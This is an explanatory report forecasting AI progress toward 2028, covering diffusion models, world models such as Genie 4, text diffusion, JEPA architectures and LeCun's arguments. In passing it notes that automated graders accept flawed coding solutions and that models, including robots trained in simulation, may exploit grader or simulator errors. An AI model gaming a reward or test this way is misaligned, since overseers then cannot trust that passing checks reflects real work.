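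In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) raises a different objection, that a lab could fully automate AI research and still not get a generally capable system. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of someone doing the work. For example, Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up investment). Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when there is no data, and a simulation can't supply the reactions of real customers and voters. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre would therefore get better at tests, but not necessarily at the work those tests are meant to measure. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic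 graders accept on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark.

But automated researchers could invent a way for models to learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that they could tell good learning methods from bad ones without varied real problems to test them on. This seems too pessimistic, because a lab could hold back whole categories of existing tasks and see which method learns them fastest, and the leading labs already have hundreds of millions of users bringing them real problems. Still, Reed has a strong case that the other thresholds could lag well behind automated AI research, because an AI will need practice before it can take over a law firm's negotiations or clear a stranger's table, and faster research can't supply that practice by itself.

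### A steeper curve with the same ceiling

In terms of the S-curve, the loop raises the growth rate r but doesn't change the ceiling K of any one method. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 1,024 hours, the time horizon reaches half its ceiling after 40 months. At twice the pace, it would get there in 20 months, before the end of 2028. A stronger loop therefore makes it more likely that AI will be highly capable by 2028 and that today's methods will have started to level off by then.

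AI that speeds up research could also shorten the wait for the next method. Suppose gains from RL flatten in mid-2027 and finding a successor would take four years at the old pace. At twice the pace, researchers would find it in mid-2029, which is still too late. At three times the pace, they would find it in late 2028, with almost no time left to train a large model with it. At either pace, unpredictable text would remain unpredictable, and a robot could still practise on a real table only in real time.

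## Diffusion models: how they work and what scaling has given them

A robot could practice far more on simulated tables than on a real one, if the simulation were accurate enough. Diffusion models produce much of today's realistic synthetic video, so they are an obvious starting point. They can also write text several times faster than an ordinary language model.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

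Training starts with a clean example x0, such as an image stored as a long list of numbers. A program draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two:

x(t) = a(t) × x0 + b(t) × ε, where a(t)² + b(t)² = 1

The schedule, a(t) and b(t), runs from the clean image at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture and the value of t, usually with a caption, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

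L = average of ‖ε − εθ(x(t), t)‖²

Here εθ is the network's prediction, and the average covers many images, noise levels and draws of noise. Nobody has to label the images, because the right answer is the noise the program added.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats. It can't produce a good image in one step. Suppose half the training images are plain black and half plain white. Given pure noise, the guess at the image with the lowest squared error is grey, which matches neither. But if the random start is slightly bright, a small step keeps it slightly bright, the next guess is a lighter grey, and after enough steps the image is white. In a real picture, the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

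Most developers now use a variant called flow matching, according to *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In training, an image x0 is mixed with noise ε along a straight line, x(t) = (1 − t) × x0 + t × ε, and the network learns to predict ε − x0, the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps, 50 in the paper's experiments.

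### Diffusion transformers and their scaling laws

A diffusion model can also be a transformer, because "transformer" describes a network and "diffusion" describes a way of training and using one. The alternative to diffusion is next-token prediction, not the transformer. Early diffusion models used convolutional networks, which mostly combine neighbouring pixels. William Peebles and Saining Xie showed in 2023 that a transformer works well instead, and most large diffusion models now use one. Chickering and colleagues' models compress a 512 × 512 image into a 32 × 32 grid and treat each cell as a token, which makes 1,024 tokens. Attention then moves information between the cells, much as it does between words.

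Diffusion transformers also follow scaling laws. Chickering and colleagues, who work at the video company Luma AI, trained models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using between 10^19 and 10^22 operations. Loss fell as a power law towards a floor, as it does for language models. To get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute. The optimum was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for text. The optimum for a 2-billion-parameter model would therefore be 400 billion image tokens, or about 390 million images. Training on twice the optimal amount of data per parameter, with compute held fixed, raised the loss by less than 0.5%, so a developer with plenty of images can make a smaller, cheaper model that is almost as good.

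*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) had already found scaling laws for video. Neither result predicts what models will be able to do. Chickering and colleagues found that, even among measures of image quality, some favour bigger models and others more data. Their largest runs also used about a two-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### What Google's Veo 3 learned without being taught

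Language models learned to translate and summarise without specific training in either, and video models may be starting to learn visual tasks in a similar way. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video model from their own company, Google DeepMind. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. In a maze task, they told it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each, measured seven tasks more carefully, and analysed 18,384 videos in total.

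Some of the measured results, each counting the best of ten attempts, were:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |
| Separating out and lining up the animals in a picture | up to 93% | Veo 2: about chance |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline) | 0.74 | Google's image editor Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Detecting edges (accuracy score) | 0.77 | Best specialised model: 0.90 |

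The improvement was fast, since Google announced the two Veo models only about five months apart. But allowing ten attempts is generous. If every maze were equally hard, a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would mean only a 14% chance on each. If some mazes are easier than others, the average chance per attempt is higher. Retrying is easy when a program can check the path, but a robot carrying a glass gets only one attempt.

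A language model also rewrote the instructions before Veo received them, and may have solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudokus. To check, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the images. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot-navigation task, so Veo probably contributed to solving those. They liken Veo's frame-by-frame solutions to a language model's written reasoning. A system that could sketch a scene and change it step by step might overcome some of the visual weaknesses that Legg's test for minimal AGI would expose.

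### Simulated worlds for robots

Unlike an ordinary video generator, a world model has to respond to actions, as Google's Genie series does. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) describes how Genie 3 builds each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's last action, the way a language model adds tokens. The series is not simply diffusion on a larger scale, though a model can work frame by frame and still use diffusion to draw each frame.

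Genie 4, which Google DeepMind unveiled on 27 October 2026, produces photorealistic scenes with sound and lets users change the weather or add people by typing. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. A Gemini language model can plan the steps and check frames. The video company Runway released a competitor, GWM Worlds 2, some months earlier.

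Robotics is the use that matters most for the forecast. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so developers could rehearse before using a real robot. It also reports that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February to build a simulator for its cars. Genie runs in real time, so a single simulated robot learns no faster than a real one. The gain comes from running thousands of simulations at once, without injuring anyone or damaging anything.

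These worlds are not yet reliable. Google's *Project Genie* announcement lists departures from real-world physics among Genie 3's known problems. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details in Genie 4 still drift over time and that objects can abruptly change or vanish. Transformer quotes another developer, World Labs, as saying that Genie 3 and World Labs' own comparable model show only "what a viewer would see, not what is". A viewer may not notice that a cup has become slightly wider, but a robot's grip depends on the cup's width. Training could make this worse, because a robot rewarded in simulation may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as language models exploit a flawed grader.

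The two-minute limit is also a problem for longer chores. The limit doubled in the nearly 15 months after Genie 3 came out in August 2025. At that rate, it would reach about seven minutes by the end of 2028, which might be enough to clear a table but probably not to load the dishwasher as well. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and the limit may partly reflect what Google is willing to spend per user.

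Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI released GPT-3 a little over a year after GPT-2, and GPT-4 four years after GPT-2. At the same pace, world models would reach the equivalent of GPT-3 in 2027 and of GPT-4 in about 2030. Developers have far more chips now than OpenAI had in 2019, which could speed this up. But the most useful data, first-person video of ordinary chores, is so scarce that start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

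### Writing text by filling in blanks

For text, masking usually takes the place of noise. In the version that Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, write out, a program picks a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, including those that come later. The loss is

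L = −average of (1/r) × Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and dividing by r corrects for how many there are. In a 100-token passage with r = 0.1, about ten tokens are hidden. Dividing their total loss by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, which makes it comparable with the loss on a fully masked passage.

To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks, fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest probability, and repeats. Filling in several at once saves time, but the model then chooses each one independently of the others in that step. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit, it could write "New Angeles". Filling in fewer tokens per step makes such errors rarer but is slower. Most large systems therefore write in blocks of perhaps 4 to 256 tokens, finishing one block before starting the next.

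Three systems made text diffusion look practical in 2025. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that researchers in China trained from scratch, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. The start-up Inception showed the first version of Mercury. Google presented Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheapest models. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* noted in early 2026 that Google had said nothing more about Gemini Diffusion.

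Google DeepMind has since released DiffusionGemma, whose weights anyone can download. The company made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary language model with 25 billion parameters, using less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Tokens per second |
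|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |

The last two models' speeds come from different hardware or an outside service, so they are only roughly comparable. Gemma 4's speed includes a common shortcut in which the system drafts a few tokens ahead and then checks them.

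DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 but clearly worse, scoring 19 points lower in mathematics. It recovers most of those points when it generates one token at a time with the same weights, so the retraining itself did limited damage to its mathematical ability. Its reasoning is also shorter in its fast mode, which probably explains some of the gap.

DiffusionGemma's speed advantage depends on how many people are using the chip. With one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so processing 256 tokens in one pass takes only about three times as long as processing one, and each pass finishes about 20 tokens on average. With many users, an ordinary model can keep the chip busy by handling their requests together, and its total output overtakes DiffusionGemma's at around 32 simultaneous requests. A lab that runs thousands of research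 agents, or generates millions of attempts for RL, would therefore save little or no compute by switching to this kind of diffusion. The lab could get an urgent answer sooner, which is why Inception sells Mercury for phone calls and search.

Nvidia's models lose less quality but gain less speed. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026) reports 98.7% of a 30-billion-parameter model's benchmark quality at 2.4 times its speed. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes models that can switch between diffusion and next-token prediction, and reports that the 8-billion-parameter one matches Qwen3-8B's accuracy at four times its throughput.

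The largest text diffusion models of known size have about 100 billion parameters. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted an ordinary model of that size into a diffusion model. The converted model averaged 73.2 across 47 benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for the original and 73.6 for a smaller ordinary model from Alibaba. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (September 2026), Inception said its new model was, to its knowledge, the largest text diffusion model anyone had trained, but didn't give its size. Inception compares the model's quality with low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well below the leading ones, and says it is already training a larger model.

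### The cost of training

Companies convert ordinary autoregressive models into diffusion models because training a diffusion model from scratch takes more compute. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) reported that a method that adds continuous noise to text needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model. A 2025 study put the figure at 16 times for masked diffusion. Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) and found a much smaller gap.

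About a third of the old gap came from how researchers measured it. They had scored diffusion models with an upper bound on the loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the blanks. When Wang and colleagues scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in the blanks, the penalty fell from 17.8 times to 12.8. Writing in 32-token blocks, with separate parts of the network for finished and unfinished text, cut it to 7.8, and 4-token blocks cut it to 3.0. But a model that writes in one-token blocks is an ordinary language model, so smaller blocks give up some of the benefit of diffusion.

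If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 7.8-fold compute penalty means a delay of about 15 months, and a threefold penalty about eight months. The main experiments stopped at 10^20 operations, 1/200,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the penalty could be quite different at the scale of leading models. The type of noise may also matter. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that replacing tokens with random ones scaled slightly better than masking them, and worked best with more parameters and less data.

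### Does diffusion solve the shortage of text?

Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that diffusion's extra compute is worthwhile because a diffusion model can keep learning from text it has already been trained on. They trained 100 models of each kind on the same small collections of text, between 25 million and 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. Ordinary models did better at first, then began to overfit. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model, trained for 500 passes, had a lower loss than the best ordinary model, trained for 50.

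Every pass hides different tokens, so the diffusion model gets a new exercise from the same passage. An ordinary model predicts the same tokens from the same preceding text each time. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text contains a constant, 15.4 for ordinary models, that sets how soon repetition stops helping. For diffusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate it at about 500. Repeated text is then worth this many passes over new text:

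| Passes over the same text | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 91 |

At four passes over the text, the difference is trivial. If usable text came to 100 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range, even a heavily overtrained model in 2028 would make only about 20 passes over it. Diffusion would then get about 65% more out of the text, which probably wouldn't justify several times the compute. Diffusion makes more sense in fields where data is already scarce, such as robotics and medicine.

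Labs may get the same benefit without diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large parameters. Kim and colleagues' work at Stanford on the same kind of penalty supports the same conclusion. Labs will probably try these methods first because they work with the models labs already train.

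### How much of the 2028 forecast rests on diffusion?

The forecast for knowledge work and automated AI research depends very little on diffusion. The trends in time horizon and the ECI come from ordinary language models and would continue without new diffusion models. Fast text diffusion could shorten some jobs that must run step by step, but an agent that spends most of its time waiting for experiments would gain little from generating text faster.

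Diffusion matters much more for LeCun's test, and so for the strongest threshold, which combines that test with Hassabis's full list. A simulator good enough to teach a robot unfamiliar chores could replace much of the real practice that robots now need, though it would not by itself make them learn from as little practice as a person. For such a simulator to exist by the end of 2028, world models would have to simulate the physics of contact and grip accurately over several minutes, and Genie 4 can't yet keep every object in the scene. LeCun doubts that generating pixels is the right way to build one.

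## JEPA: how it works and what it has achieved

A diffusion model that simulates a kitchen has to draw all of it, down to the reflections on the kettle. A JEPA, the design LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts an abstract representation of the kitchen without drawing it. If that representation keeps what matters for a task, a robot can use the predictions to choose its actions.

### How a JEPA learns

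Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA on video at Meta. A program cuts a clip into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each two frames long, and removes some of them. An encoder turns the patches that are left, x, into vectors. A predictor takes those vectors, together with markers for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts a vector for each missing patch. Another network, the target encoder, processes the complete clip, y, and supplies the vectors the predictor should have produced. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the predicted vectors and the target vectors:

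L = average of ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖

Here E is the encoder, P the predictor, m the position markers and E′ the target encoder. V-JEPA 2 measures distance by adding up absolute differences over the missing patches only. I-JEPA, from 2023, does the same with parts of a still image.

The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers. A JEPA can therefore use the same kind of network as a language model, though it predicts something different.

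### Why predict representations?

Assran and colleagues illustrate LeCun's case for discarding unpredictable detail with a field of grass. A model can learn to predict the path of a moving object, but not the exact position of each blade. A JEPA's encoder can leave the blades out of the representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

LeCun thinks language models avoid this problem only because text is unusually predictable. He said in Seoul that this is why they do well at code and mathematics, and that most real-world information is far less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A language model can also give every possible next token a probability, whereas a video has too many possible next frames to list.

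*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes when it plans by generating pixels. This speed is a better argument for JEPA than LeCun's claim, in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), that a generative model that tries to predict "every detail of the future" will fail. His claim is too strong as a criticism of diffusion models, which can draw one plausible arrangement of blades of grass, for example, without predicting the real one.

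JEPA also has some theoretical support. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) derives a limit on how much worse a JEPA's plans can be than the best ones. The limit involves a trade-off, because a larger representation can describe the world more accurately but needs more data to learn. In the paper's experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard.

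But some unpredictable things matter. If a cup near the edge of a table might fall or stay put, a JEPA that makes a single prediction can only predict one outcome or a compromise between the two. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that predicts a range of futures, but support for it so far comes only from theory and toy experiments.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

The objective above has an easy but useless solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every clip the same vector, the predictor can always output that vector, and the loss is zero. Language models and diffusion models can't collapse in this way, because their targets are real tokens or known noise. A JEPA helps create its own targets, so it needs extra protection against collapse.

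In V-JEPA 2, the target encoder's weights are a running average of the main encoder's recent weights, updated after each training step. Training never adjusts the target encoder directly to make the predictions easier. This prevents collapse in practice, but producing the same output for every input would still give a loss of zero, so the loss function does not rule out collapse.

VICReg, a method from 2021, adds two penalties to the training loss. The first penalises any coordinate of the representation that varies too little across a batch of examples, which discourages the encoder from giving every input the same output. The second penalises coordinates that vary together, which stops the encoder from repeating one piece of information many times.

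LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, goes further. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes the whole distribution of representations towards a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg checks the representations along many random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve. LeJEPA needs no slowly updated copy of the encoder. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on the representations of a 0.6-billion-parameter model identified 78.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and that training stayed stable for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

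Researchers can also freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the predictor. The targets then can't collapse, but the predictor never learns about anything the encoder leaves out.

A JEPA that avoids full collapse can still lose information it needs. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on DROID, a collection of real robot videos with a different scene in each episode. The background is the easiest thing to predict because it stays the same throughout a video, so the encoder kept the background and dropped the robot arm. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because the representations still differed from one video to the next. Plans made with this model were no better than leaving the arm still.

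Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by also training the model to infer, from two consecutive representations, which action the robot had taken between them, which requires keeping track of the arm. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) and *CF-JEPA* (2026) tackle related problems, so although a JEPA's main attraction is that it discards what it can't predict, this still causes errors.

### Planning by search

A JEPA trained only on video can't tell a robot what its actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, which also receives the robot's actions. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans by solving

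best actions = the a₁, …, a_T that minimise ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; current state) − E(goal image)‖

The program looks for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a photograph of the finished task. It draws many random sequences of actions and predicts the outcome of each. It keeps the sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again.

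A new task then requires only a new goal image, with no reward or further training. But the search needs a reasonable measure of distance to the goal. If a robot has to go around an obstacle, the first step of the right plan may make the scene look less like the goal.

### What V-JEPA 2 achieved

V-JEPA 2 has about 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. V-JEPA 2-AC then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Without further training, it controlled robot arms in two labs that were not in those recordings. It succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an Italian news report.

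That is a good result for so little robot data, but the tests were small and the robot had help. Assran and colleagues averaged their success rates over ten trials, and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. For pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the robot two intermediate images, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The program switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps, so people had done much of the long-range planning. A household chore also involves many such moves, and at 80% per object, a robot would clear ten objects without a failure only 11% of the time.

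V-JEPA 2 also did well at understanding video. Its score for anticipating what a person will do next was 44% higher than the previous best. Assran and colleagues also connected its encoder to a language model, an early example of a transformer with JEPA added. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, the best result at the time for a model of about 8 billion parameters.

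Scaling helped modestly. On six tests of recognising objects and actions, raising the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million added 1.0 percentage point to accuracy, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million parameters to 1 billion added 1.5. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points. Accuracy reached 88.2%, and the error rate fell by about a quarter.

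### A scaling law, and how small JEPAs still are

The first JEPA scaling law that researchers have checked on larger models came out in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of a frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. Their data covered 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, or a little over three working years. They measured how far the predicted representations were from the real ones over nine steps, and fitted

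L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute and E is the floor. The exponent changes with compute, so the curve has an extra bend compared with an ordinary power law. Zholus and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked it on models with 4 and 8 billion. On real-robot video, where the error is about 0.22, the prediction was off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

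The curve also shows that these models are running out of useful data. By the fitted constants, going from 10^21 to 10^22 operations removes about 58% of the error above the floor, and going to 10^23 removes 67% of what remains. For language models, each tenfold increase in operations removes only about 30% of this error. A curve this steep soon reaches its floor, and the largest RoboJEPA model is already within about 3% of it. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data, not just bigger models.

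However, training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor. The encoder also matters, since predictors built on the older V-JEPA 2 encoder did not scale predictably.

In simulation, new abilities appeared at different amounts of compute:

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | about 10^20 |
| Doing so while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
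| Going around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

On a real robot arm, Zholus and colleagues gave the model only a picture of the final result, with no intermediate images. They also tested two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. The success rates were:

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
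| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA had to work without the intermediate images that V-JEPA 2-AC was given, so its 27% doesn't show that it is the worse model. The comparison with the π models is also inexact, because they had extra training on this type of robot and may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. Still, they were clearly better at the hardest of the three tasks.

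RoboJEPA's largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, not counting the encoder's training. That is about 1/200 of the estimated training compute for GPT-4 and 1/5,000 of that for Grok 4. Colossus 2, running at 30% of its peak speed, could complete the RoboJEPA run's operations in under four minutes. Most JEPA experiments are far smaller. *UniJEPA* (2026), for example, describes a 15-million-parameter model that trains on a single GPU in a few hours. A large lab could easily supply thousands of times more compute, but it could not quickly increase the number of recordings of robots at work by as much.

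The new law covers only the predictor, because the encoder was frozen. It doesn't predict how much a JEPA would improve if a lab scaled up the encoder, which is the part with plentiful data, and trained it on more video.

### H-JEPA: planning over longer spans

Planning far ahead is difficult for an ordinary JEPA because errors build up with every predicted step, and the number of possible action sequences grows. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs. In most of the experiments, each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below, using its own, more abstract representation. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the level that controls the robot.

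Zhang and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. In one, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It succeeded 18% of the time with a single-level JEPA, 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level model also used less compute for planning than the single-level one. A three-level design in which all levels share one representation did about half as well, so the more abstract representations helped in addition to the division into shorter stages. The upper levels kept the robot's position in the maze and dropped the pose of its legs.

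The gains were smaller for handling objects, which is what LeCun's test requires. The upper levels dropped fast-changing details only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, as legs change faster than the body's position. In the manipulation tasks, everything changed at similar speeds and little abstraction emerged. The three-level model did badly at one of these tasks, pushing a T-shaped block. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because the recordings were too short, which left that model with only 58% as much training data as the single-level one.

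On the real-robot videos from DROID, adding a second level brought the planned movements closer to those of the human operator. But this comparison used only recordings, and Zhang and colleagues name control of a physical robot as the next step. Search also still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts from 25 to 800 candidate plans at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces those rounds with a single pass that proposes good plans.

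### What a JEPA recovers, and where it is brittle

A low prediction error doesn't prove that a JEPA has captured how the world works. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that LeJEPA must capture this under certain conditions. The proof assumes a world with a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which produce the images in some complicated way. LeJEPA learns to give two images from nearby moments similar representations, while SIGReg keeps the representations distributed in a bell curve.

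Suppose each hidden variable also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with its own value a moment later. Any coordinate that the model learns is then a mixture of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. Its correlation from one moment to the next is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Training rewards high correlation, so the best possible representation is purely linear. It contains the true hidden variables, changed only by a rotation or reflection. If that change doesn't affect the cost function, a plan that is optimal in the representation is also optimal in the world.

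Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve. They tested a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the angles at random from a bell curve, the match between the representation and the true angles reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the angles came from recordings of the arm reaching for targets, R² never exceeded 0.5. Most robot data also comes from goal-directed movement. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something closer to random exploration, but a robot moving at random will rarely complete a useful task such as picking up a cup.

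The theorem is more encouraging for images. LeJEPA doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions on ordinary photographs, but properties of the pictures were easier to read from its representations than from those of DINOv2, a well-known vision model trained on about 100 times as many images.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) argue in *stable-worldmodel* that standard tests can hide failures because they closely resemble the training data. A model may pass by relying on coincidences in that data and still represent contact or friction incorrectly. Their open-source platform lets researchers change the colour, shape or mass of objects and check whether a model can still plan. Tech Times, reporting on preprints from LeCun's research circle in late May, described current world models as brittle.

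### Adding JEPA to language models

LLM-JEPA, from 2025, keeps ordinary next-token prediction and adds a JEPA term:

L = next-token loss + λ × distance between P(E(text)) and E(code)

The text and the code express the same thing, such as a description of a search pattern and the pattern itself. The extra term trains the model to predict the representation of one from that of the other, and λ sets the term's weight. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models at writing search patterns, writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems.

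LLM-JEPA needs pairs of texts with the same meaning, which most writing doesn't come with. A later method, Semantic Tube Prediction, tries to remove that requirement, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026). Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) found another weakness in *ER-JEPA*: bringing two representations close together doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. They improved on LLM-JEPA by storing earlier pairs and training on them again. These experiments all used fairly narrow tasks, and they don't show whether a JEPA term would help in pretraining a leading model, where ordinary text is much more plentiful than matched pairs.

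VL-JEPA, which answers questions about images and video, predicts a representation of the answer instead of its words. "The cup fell" and "the mug dropped" have similar representations, so the model doesn't have to learn which wording a person would choose. It can also follow a live video and produce words only when they are needed. In *VL-JEPA* (2025), it outperformed ordinary vision-language models trained on the same amount of data, and responded faster. Models that generate tokens still excel at reasoning, using tools and working as agents, so the paper doesn't present VL-JEPA as a general replacement for them. Knowledge work and automated AI research depend most on those abilities.

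### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models based on JEPA. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. In March 2026 the company announced raising $1.03 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) lists Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs the company from Paris.

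In June, Tech Times reported that AMI had about a dozen staff, no product and a multi-year research plan. H-JEPA lists AMI as an affiliation for all five of its authors, so AMI already has research results, but the company has given no date for a product. Meta has also continued to work on JEPA, and its research lab produced RoboJEPA.

AMI's billion dollars would pay for less than 3% of a one-gigawatt data centre. That need not hold the company back while its models are this small. If JEPA's encoders improve with scale as language models have, AMI will need much more money or a partner that already has the chips.

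## Is a new architecture needed, and could it arrive in time?

LeCun and other sceptics expect language models to fall short of human-level AI, however large they get. Their reasons differ, and addressing one objection may not address another. For example, a JEPA might help a robot predict that a cup will fall, but its training objective, like next-token prediction, doesn't let a model keep learning after release.

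### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer irretrievably off course. If these chances are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. According to PPC Land, LeCun showed the formula at a New York University seminar. In a thread copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he grants that training can reduce e but says it can never remove the problem.

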